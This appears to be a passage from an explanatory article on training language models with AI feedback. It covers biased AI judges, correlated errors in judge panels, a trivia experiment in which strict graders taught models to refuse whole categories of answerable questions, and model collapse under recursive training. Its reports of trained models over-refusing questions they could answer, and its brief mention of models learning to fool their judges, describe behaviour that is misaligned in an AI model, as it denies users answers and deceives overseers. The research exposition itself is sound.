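The example assumes that people's errors are independent. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who consistently rewarded evasive answers, show that people can have blind spots as well.

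### Combining human and AI labels

Buying both kinds of label and pooling them hardly helps. Adding the 200 human labels to the 100,000 AI ones raises the share of correct votes from 30% to 30.07%. More generally, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI ones does not usually remove the bias.

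In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's ratings alone and another on those ratings plus three human-labelled datasets. Adding the human data raised average accuracy at predicting people's choices from 66.8% to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came on tests drawn from the same three datasets. On a fourth test, from another source, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

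One alternative is to use human effort only where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. Lambert reports that the best results in later work, including a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues, came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. He says nobody has yet worked out the right balance for all kinds of task.

Xia and colleagues instead use human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. They have the judge label the same pairs people labelled, and calculate how much the training loss (a measure of how badly a model fits the labels) changes when AI labels replace human ones. They subtract that difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. If the answers in the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets came from different models, they also give more weight to the human-labelled pairs that best represent the AI-labelled ones.

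In the example, the judge is right 30% of the time on the blind-spot questions and people are right 65% of the time, so the judge's measured bias is −35 points. Subtracting that bias from the AI vote share of 30% gives a corrected share of 65%. But the 200 human labels used to measure the bias limit the correction's precision, and AI labels add precision only where they track human judgment. If the judge's errors are unrelated to people's choices from one pair to the next, the standard error is about 4.7 points, worse than the 3.4 points from using the human labels alone.

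The choice of which pairs to label can also introduce bias. A judge can look accurate on a representative sample because its errors cancel out, for instance if it overrates long answers on some topics and short ones on others. If a team then labels mostly pairs from the topics where the judge overrates long answers, the errors no longer cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing pairs for what they reveal about human preferences after allowing for the judge's bias. In tests with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, this method reduced the estimated harm to the resulting model's choices by 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs.

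These methods make human judgment more valuable, since a few hundred careful human labels can correct many cheap AI labels. Even developers with good AI labels therefore have a reason to keep paying people to label data.

### A few models upstream of everyone

GPT-4 wrote some of UltraFeedback's answers, graded all of them and then scored models trained on the resulting dataset. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced such connections for 15 model families. The team recorded 2,778 dependencies among models, datasets and tests by hand, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model. The map for OLMo 3, an open model family, has 681 items and 1,357 links.

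Errors can spread through these links. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 that the company had accidentally trained an early version on made-up material from Claude 3, and that this version then produced the same fabrications. That model learned from its predecessor's writing, so the case is weak evidence about errors in a judge's verdicts. A count of links also doesn't measure how much influence each one has. But without records of these links, a developer who finds odd behavior in a model can't easily tell where it came from.

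Shared judges also make errors harder to see. Cui and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet as a second judge of their finished model. On one set of prompts, the model's win rate was 61% according to GPT-4 and 73.5% according to Claude, but 46.3% according to people. A second AI judge may therefore add less than it seems to, even when it comes from a different company.

Open-model researchers also rely on closed models they cannot inspect for much of their work. Hong and colleagues found that developers often justified their dependencies by citing performance, efficiency or established practice. Established practice is a weak but understandable reason to trust a grader, since results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same dataset and grader.

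Open human preference data was scarce before cheap AI labels arrived. Among the human-labelled datasets that Cui and colleagues compared with theirs, the two largest came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so open researchers already depended on what rich companies chose to publish. Those companies now keep most of their preference data private, often for licensing and intellectual property reasons, according to Djuhera and colleagues. Lambert thinks the leading laboratories treat human data as a competitive advantage, which would give them another reason for secrecy. For most users of UltraFeedback, the realistic alternative was probably no preference data at all.

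Cheap AI labels may still have prolonged the shortage of human data. Once a small team could train a chat model on AI labels and get a good score from an AI grader, it had less reason to raise money for human data. HelpSteer and Chatbot Arena show that new human judgments kept appearing, but not how many more there might have been without cheap AI labels. Even Xia and colleagues, whose method depends on human labels, used a model in place of people in some experiments because human labels were unavailable.

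## A trivia experiment: which of a judge's errors pass to the model it trains

Developers who trained models on UltraFeedback had little way to tell which of GPT-4's errors their models had learned, because many of the dataset's prompts have no agreed right answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used trivia questions, which do have right answers, to test what a model learns from its grader. They taught two small models to answer a question or say "I don't know", varying the grader across 814 training runs, and then tested the models on new questions.

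When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. But when a judge rejected most of the right answers of one kind, such as the capitals of states that no longer exist, the model stopped answering nearly all questions of that kind.

### Setting a judge's strictness

The models being trained, or students, were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, both far smaller than today's leading models. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 new ones for testing, all from one of three trivia datasets. The researchers used only the questions about the best-known subjects from one of these datasets, PopQA. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

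The grader was an answer key in some runs and one of five open models in others. These models were about the same size as the students. They saw the question and the student's answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also tried a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the reference answer. To test cause and effect, they built artificial graders with errors in known places.

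The researchers had to choose the probability at which a judge accepts an answer. With the threshold at 50%, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 80% of Llama's answers to the PopQA questions, including about half of the wrong ones, and Llama learned to answer nearly everything. Telling the judge to say yes only when certain barely changed its verdicts, so the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers. For Llama, that threshold was about 98%.

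Even a judge that knew every answer would reject most of the right ones if it were this strict. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones. Which right answers are rejected depends on the judge. This one rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right, which was below the threshold.

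### How a rejection teaches the model to refuse

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the student answer each question eight times and compares each answer's reward with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the student gives the right capital seven times and says "I don't know" once.

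| | Judge accepts the capital | Judge rejects the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | seven of 1, one of 0.5 | seven of 0, one of 0.5 |
| Group mean | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| Standard deviation | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Advantage of each right answer | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Advantage of "I don't know" | −2.65 | +2.65 |

The verdict flips the sign of every advantage. The one "I don't know" also gets an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each right answer's, because its reward is seven times as far from the mean. Changing the reward for "I don't know" to 0.1 or 0.9 would give the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

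If all eight answers to a question are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Before training, Llama gave the same right answer 32 times out of 32 for some capitals. It presumably first learned to refuse on questions where its answers already varied, then began to refuse some questions about capitals, where the algorithm strongly reinforced the refusals.

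### What stays behind

One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that the student could not guess. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions, so the student had learned which wrong answers to those questions would be accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

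Real judges produced nearly the same pattern. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. A lenient judge does harm mainly by training a student that rarely declines to answer. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with the lenient Qwen judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

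A grader's knowledge mostly doesn't pass to the model it trains either. Yue and Vance compared the trained students with untrained ones that answered each question 32 times and abstained where the answers agreed least. Both groups abstained equally often. On a scale where a perfect set of answers earns 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained ones on average. Students trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above them, and those trained by the judge with reference answers scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero. Training had mostly taught the students to do in one attempt what they could already do by answering 32 times and comparing the answers.

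These three graders did pass on a few facts. Their students gained about 0.4 to 1.2 more correct answers per 100 new questions than students whose grader had no outside knowledge. Rewards can only favour answers that the student already produces, as in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, and the student answers new questions without the grader.

Training directly on a teacher's labels can pass on more. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller models specialised for each task. The larger models improved by 7.4 points and finished 3.3 points ahead of their teachers. They gained most on tasks where teacher and student had initially made different mistakes, which suggests that each contributed knowledge the other lacked.

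### What passes on

An error spreads to new questions when the student can recognise new cases of it from the question or from its own answer. To compare errors, Yue and Vance divided each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges tended to reject | 9% |
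| Accepted wrong answers that judges in general accept | 26% |
| Rejected right answers, as strict judges do | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The 26% means that when all the judges accept the same mistakes, some of the effect spreads beyond those mistakes. The form of the answer or the kind of question explains at least half of this spread.

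Length spreads easily because a model can write a long answer to anything. Training with the grader that rewarded long wrong answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The added length can even help. With OLMo-2 as the judge, Llama's answers on one dataset roughly doubled in length. Among the questions it still answered, Llama corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The researchers read 14 of these corrections and found most genuine, though the grading had been generous to a few. The preference for length and lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in AI judges could spread in the same way to the models those judges train, with worse results.

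### Eleven rejected capitals

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained model for 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before training. It refused to give 98% of them, including Rome for the Roman Empire, Vienna for Austria-Hungary and Belgrade for Yugoslavia. It still answered almost every question about the capital of a present-day country.

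Llama could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from responding "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

Strictness alone explains some of this. When the researchers added enough random rejections to the answer key to make Llama abstain about as often, Llama refused roughly half of the former-state capitals. To measure the effect of the judge's particular choices, they took the Qwen judge at a setting where it accepted as many answers as the key did, copied its rejections into a fixed list, and then changed only the verdicts on the 12 known capitals. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12, and 90% when it rejected all 12. There were only three runs of each kind, but the results ranged from 0% to 13% when the 12 were accepted and from 79% to 100% when they were rejected.

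This is close to an ideal test of the inheritance claim, and very few examples were enough to pass on the error. A stricter grader rejected four of the 12 answers, which raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%.

The student can also end up more extreme than its judge. When Llama named a capital correctly, the strict OLMo-2 judge rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% for present-day ones, while its student refused 89% and 5% of the time. A single round of training therefore strengthened the judge's error for former states and nearly erased it for present-day ones. Only an experiment over several generations could show how such errors change with repeated training.

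The loss extended beyond capitals to new questions asking which country a place is in. Students trained by the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. Students trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### Why the usual numbers miss it

The 750 ordinary test questions included only 11 about former-state capitals whose answers Llama knew. If it refuses all 11, its abstention rate rises by 1.5 percentage points. Each refusal earns 0.5 instead of 1, so its score falls by about 0.7 points out of 100. Both changes are easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs, even though the model has stopped answering a whole category of questions.

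Students trained by a strict judge also refused less on other kinds of question. Overall, they withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, while students trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same abstention rate. The total was therefore nearly the same, and only its distribution across kinds of question had changed.

A careful developer might well choose a setting that causes this damage. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored about 81 points, compared with 82 at the lenient threshold, and made only a third as many mistakes. But Llama also refused to answer 42% of the questions about former-state capitals on average, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%. The figure was 38% with another judge, and only 3% and 7% with the remaining two. A developer who tracked only accuracy and abstention would have no reason to pay for a closer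 look.

### Why a jury makes the same mistake

Yue and Vance tested an obvious, cheap safeguard, which is to have five AI judges vote. The jury was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, but at the same strictness it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. After training with this jury, Llama refused 95% of the unseen capitals and the Qwen student refused 85%. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

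Votes help when the voters make different mistakes. For judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on examples that 100 people had labelled. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 examples, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by 0.2 points, which was within the noise.

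Better judges make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. The models chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a panel of strong judges added independent information, but the mixed panel was right slightly less often than these three alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families under one prompt did not restore independence.

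Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't establish why the mistakes converge. It suggests, however, that a second AI opinion may become less useful as a safeguard as the judges improve.

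### When the grader is the problem

An answer key can do similar damage. The key for one dataset, NQ-open, listed too few acceptable answers and rejected 37% to 39% of the right ones. These false rejections were spread across all kinds of question, and the students learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored lower than it had before training. In four of six runs, the Qwen student refused every question. Those four runs were also worse than the capitals case because the students, when forced to answer, were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

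So the danger lies in systematic false rejections, whoever makes them. This counts against treating AI feedback as uniquely harmful, as does the fact that with Sonnet as the judge, neither student refused to name any capital it had known.

Good reference answers help weaker judges a great deal. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 model answers, most of them to business and finance questions, and measured how closely AI judges agreed with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When choosing between a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it could answer itself but only 0.30 on those it couldn't. An expert's reference answer raised the second score to 0.83, while using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference lowered that score to 0.16.

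Ignorance is therefore one cause of bad verdicts, but not the main one in the trivia experiment. The strict Qwen judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the general trivia questions whose right answers it rejected. It rejected those answers because its threshold was too high. A model trained by a judge that saw the reference answer lost no correct answers about capitals at the normal threshold, but when Yue and Vance made that judge equally strict, it passed its own pattern of rejections to the model.

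References also have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4-written references in MT-Bench, one of the tests used to grade Zephyr, and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. Judges given a subtly wrong reference agreed with experts less than judges given none. The experts needed about an hour to write and verify each new question and answer. But GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as expert-written references once people had confirmed they were correct, so experts can check answers instead of writing them.

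A model may not need a judge to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance had each untrained student answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Students trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, and refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. The method takes 24,000 short answers, while a judge may have to grade up to 30,720 in every run.

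This vote works less well when the student is confidently wrong. The Qwen student was overconfident on one dataset and finished 3.4 points below the answer-key version. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right number takes some labelled questions, and 100 of them gave only a rough estimate. Sonnet's students scored 2 points higher on average than the self-trained ones, so a stronger judge still helps.

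### How far trivia carries

Short answers make this experiment unusually clean, but they limit what it shows about chat models. Both of the lost categories came from PopQA. The training included a penalty that kept students close to their original answers. Without it, many more answers changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs. The judge's pattern of rejections also passed to smaller students, but more weakly.

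Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful open-ended requests across ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in any category, so the researchers had nothing to test and trained no models. Whether blind spots spread this way in open-ended writing remains unknown.

The effect also depended on how strict the judge was. When the judge used its lenient threshold, the trained model lost few or no correct answers about capitals. Preference training has no such threshold, because the judge always picks a winner, so it may pass on a judge's biases differently. The experiment also did not cover models that learn to fool their judges, a separate problem that gives developers a reason to prefer rewards a program can check.

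### Counting rejections by kind

Yue and Vance recommend an audit before training. The developer collects the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, has the judge grade them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the trained model will probably stop answering that kind. After training, the developer counts the model's refusals for each kind.

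The first count needs no human labels, because an answer that a model gives at least 31 times out of 32 is usually right. For Llama, 92% of these answers were right. The strict judges rejected 75% of these answers on questions about former states, compared with 39% to 46% across all questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) supports a similar approach to evaluation, estimating a judge's error rates separately for different groups of answers. Hossain and colleagues would add a small set of trusted labels to reveal mistakes that the judges share. Some of their methods use about 100.

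The audit takes little effort, but it can miss problems. At the strictest setting, its counts ranked fairly well which kinds of question Llama would refuse, but at the more moderate setting they predicted almost nothing about its refusals. The choice of categories matters even more. PopQA's own labels put all capitals in one group. Of the ten kinds of question compared for Llama, that group had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%, because most of its questions were about familiar countries. Someone who counted only by those labels would have judged capitals the safest category. The researchers found the problem by noticing that many of the rejected answers were about states that no longer exist.

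## Model collapse: what happens when models train on earlier models' outputs

Yue and Vance followed their graders' errors through one round of training. Most research on longer chains leaves out the grader and studies models that each train on text written by the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that in early model collapse rare material disappears, and in late model collapse the outputs lose most of their variety and barely resemble the original data.

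### A bell curve that shrinks

The effect appears even in a model that consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher draws n numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's mean and variance from them, draws n new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It is slightly too low on average, because numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one:

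expected variance after t rounds = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each new estimate differs from the previous mean by about a tenth of the current standard deviation and later rounds don't correct the error. After 100 rounds, the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the final distribution is too narrow and centered in the wrong place.

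Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance no longer falls. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of a corrected chain eventually goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at three-quarters of its starting value. With n = 100, a typical corrected chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at 100%.

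Larger samples make this much slower. With 10,000 numbers a round, even the uncorrected estimate keeps 99% of the variance after 100 rounds. But rare things are still poorly sampled. If one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 1,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A model trained only on those documents would then have no way to recover it.

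### Church towers and jackrabbits

Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best fit. To see the combined effect, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage from the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process.

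The researchers measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as roughly the number of equally likely options, so lower is better. On real articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, a clear but partial loss, since the model had scored 115 before any fine-tuning. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

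The decline was more obvious in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with shaky architectural history, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Much of the later text was repetitive, but penalising repetition made things worse, doubling the perplexity.

### Replacing data or adding to it

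In the harsher version of this experiment, each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data accumulates in practice. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably a growing mixture of human and machine text.

They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples with noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from labels that its predecessor generated, with fresh noise added. The error of the nth model is then

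replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

adding: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Earlier work had established the error formula for replacing the old data with each model's outputs. When the outputs are added to the old data instead, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and contributes 1/i² as much to the squared error. These 1/i² terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the chain runs.

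| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations (first = 1) | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output only, in ever larger amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all outputs so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A larger quantity of synthetic data therefore helps, but without the original data the error still grows without limit.

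Small language models behaved the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data at each generation, the smallest model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 11 by the fourth generation and 18 by the tenth. Making the replacement set larger each generation gave a perplexity of 9 at the fourth. Adding the synthetic data to the original stories gave slightly under 6, a small improvement that probably came from longer training on a bigger pool.

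GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself AI-generated. A fixed original dataset protected the models from collapse, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The way a model generates text also affects collapse. When the researchers made the model stick more closely to its most likely words, perplexity under replacement reached almost 19,000 by the tenth generation. Shumailov and colleagues also used a method that favours likely text, which probably sped up the collapse they saw.

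Keeping the original data does not preserve everything. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when generated pictures were added to the original ones. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared, even though the model could reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

### What an imperfect filter can do

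Developers also rarely train on everything a model writes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be. Suppose a fraction p of the generated answers are wrong, and the filter keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data when (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

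p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

In a simplified problem with two categories and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the trained model becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly wrong above it. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so a mediocre filter can make very bad data usable for training.

The formula uses overall rates, however, and a filter that does well on average can still do badly on some kinds of questions. Suppose that on one kind, the same filter keeps 30% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The threshold for those questions is only 25%. If the generator gets 30% of them wrong, most of the filtered answers will be wrong, even though most of the unfiltered answers were right.

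Feng and colleagues tested filtering on the answers of a small model trained on 200,000 correct examples to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise a matrix. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, but with a perfect filter the accuracy nearly doubled. The first model's output already contained good answers for the filter to select. When the first model produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19% of the time.

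A stronger model does not always select better training data. In one test, Llama 3 selected which news summaries written by Llama 2 to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself, but its selections worked only about as well as random ones, and Llama 2's selections from its own output worked better. Both models selected the summaries to which they gave the highest probability, though, and asking Llama 3 to grade the summaries might have produced a different result.

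Some claims about the benefits of filtering are overstated. In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) reports that a model trained on filtered data improved by 6.6% over five generations, but that gain is measured from a dip after the first round. The model finished with the same score it started with, while the score of a model trained without filtering fell by 3.5%.

For generated text, these experiments support Lambert's view that collapse is an outdated worry. Besides using human data and quality filters, developers guard against collapse by training models on the outputs of several teacher models and removing duplicates. But a quality filter is itself a judge, and developers apply it in every round.

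### How a slight preference takes over

Freezing limits generated text to a narrowing range of what earlier models happened to write. In judgments, it makes one judge's preferences dominate, including any it has by mistake. The text can stay fluent and accurate while this happens, so a developer watching for signs of collapse may see nothing wrong.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the mathematics. A model generates several candidates, a judge picks one, and the next model trains on the winners. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, so a candidate's chance of winning is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward score. If there are many candidates, one round changes the probability of an output x to

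new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B cancels the average and leaves the odds:

odds of A to B after t rounds = starting odds × e^(t × (r(A) − r(B)))

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 1.1, a 10% edge for A. From an even split, the odds after 20 rounds are 1.1^20, or 6.7 to 1, so A makes up 87% of the outputs. After 50 rounds it makes up more than 99%.

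The judge's preference does not get stronger during this process. In a direct comparison, it would pick A only 52.4% of the time. An audit would need nearly 1,800 comparisons to put that figure two standard errors from an even split, so a bias too small for most audits to detect can decide almost every output.

Choosing between only two candidates at a time slows this by about half at first. Changing the judge can reverse it. A new judge with a 10% edge for B would restore the even split in another 20 rounds, unless B had already vanished from the data.

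Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection are equivalent to a single run of RLHF with 1/t of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Many rounds of gentle selection can therefore cause the same problems as over-training in a single run, such as the stock reassurances in the answers of Anthropic's early constitutional model.

The researchers also showed that a bias can grow unintentionally. They used an image generator to produce pictures from ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships, and selected the ones that an image classifier identified most confidently. They didn't select by class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix became increasingly uneven over ten rounds. An AI judge that rewards clarity could favour easy topics in the same way.

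### How reference data holds a preference back

A remedy is to mix a fixed set of reference data into every round. In the example with a 10% edge, suppose that a share m of each round's training data comes from a reference set split evenly between A and B. If A's current share is a, its next share is

m × 0.5 + (1 − m) × 1.1a / (1 + 0.1a)

The share stops changing when the reference data and the judge shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions. With 20% reference data, it stops at 59%.

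| Reference data in each round | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 52% |

The stronger the judge's preference for A, the more reference data it takes to limit A's share. If that preference doubled A's odds each round, A's share would still settle at 82% with 20% reference data.

Keeping all the old data was enough to limit the error in the regression experiment, but it works less well when a judge selects the outputs. If each round adds a batch of selected outputs as large as the original dataset, A's share of the pool reaches about 56% after 20 rounds and 60% after 100, and it keeps rising. Random errors partly cancel as the pool grows, but the judge's selection always shifts the pool toward A.

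Ferbach and colleagues repeated the image experiment with real photographs making up two-thirds of the training data. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the classifier's confidence rose a little before levelling off.

Those results assume that the judge's taste stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets it drift towards whatever the model produces, as people's tastes may. Without reference data, the outcome depended on the starting point. A simulated user who initially preferred planes ended up with more than 95% planes after 20 rounds, and one who preferred cats ended up with mostly cats. When 90% of each round's data came from a balanced reference set, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

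Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data gives the system a single stable outcome, whatever its starting point. Their proof requires more than five-sixths of the data to be reference data, and far more when preferences are strong. At the settings used in their experiment, the proof holds only if fewer than one example in ten billion is synthetic. The experiment stayed stable with one synthetic example in ten, so the condition is much stricter than necessary, and the theory gives little practical guidance on how much reference data to use.

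The makeup of the reference data matters as well as the amount. In another test, the researchers wanted to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output while the user preferred planes. A balanced reference set failed when it made up half the data, but a set weighted towards the threatened classes succeeded at a third. At the prices the researchers assigned, the weighted set cost a third less than a balanced set that succeeded at 80% of the data, although a balanced set between 50% and 80% might have succeeded for less.

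Wei and colleagues modelled human users, but a developer who uses each newly trained model as the next judge creates a similar loop. The reference data would then be the only part of the loop that doesn't change, and it keeps outputs close to whatever it contains. If Anthropic had mixed its old human harm labels into every round, its models would have stayed close to evasive refusals. Relying on reference data as a remedy therefore gives developers a reason to keep human judgments, and to pay for new ones when the old ones turn out to be wrong.

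### Judges that disagree

Variety can also survive without reference data if outputs are selected by reward functions that favour different things. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) used two reward functions and picked one at random to make the selection in each round, with probabilities q and 1 − q. They prove that if the two favour clearly separate kinds of output, the model settles on a mixture of both. As the separation grows, each kind's share of the mixture approaches the share of rounds in which its reward function made the selection.

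They tested this on the same ten classes of images, with each reward function favouring one class. They measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes. The outputs had the variety of about three classes with an even split between two preferences, and of more than five classes with an even split among five. But with a 30/70 split between two preferences, the equivalent number of classes was 1.04, almost the same as with a single preference.

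The selection formula helps explain why. Suppose each judge multiplies the odds of its own favourite by x, the less-used judge decides a fraction q of cases, and its favourite has become rare. In one round, that favourite's share changes by a factor of about qx + (1 − q)/x. The rare answer recovers only if this factor is greater than 1, which requires x to be greater than (1 − q)/q. With an even split, any preference is enough. With a 30/70 split, each judge has to multiply the odds by more than 2.3, or the less-used judge's favourite dies out. If each judge multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the judge that decides 30% of cases would eventually have no influence on the outputs.

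A panel of AI judges therefore protects variety only if its members disagree and have similar influence. This is hard to achieve because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The judges in these image experiments were classifiers with a few fixed preferences. Experiments that pass traits between fine-tuned language models come closer to what happens in chat models.

### When every example is a success

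A series of models trained on earlier models' outputs can fail even when no judge's preferences affect which outputs are kept. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, had a language model with 7 billion parameters clean up files on a computer. An attempt counted as a success if it deleted at least 5% of the disposable files, kept the protected ones and left the system usable. In each round, they trained a new add-on to the same base model, using successes from up to three recent rounds and a fixed set of 500 examples. Selection depended only on whether the job was done, so a preference for one style of answer could not explain a failure.

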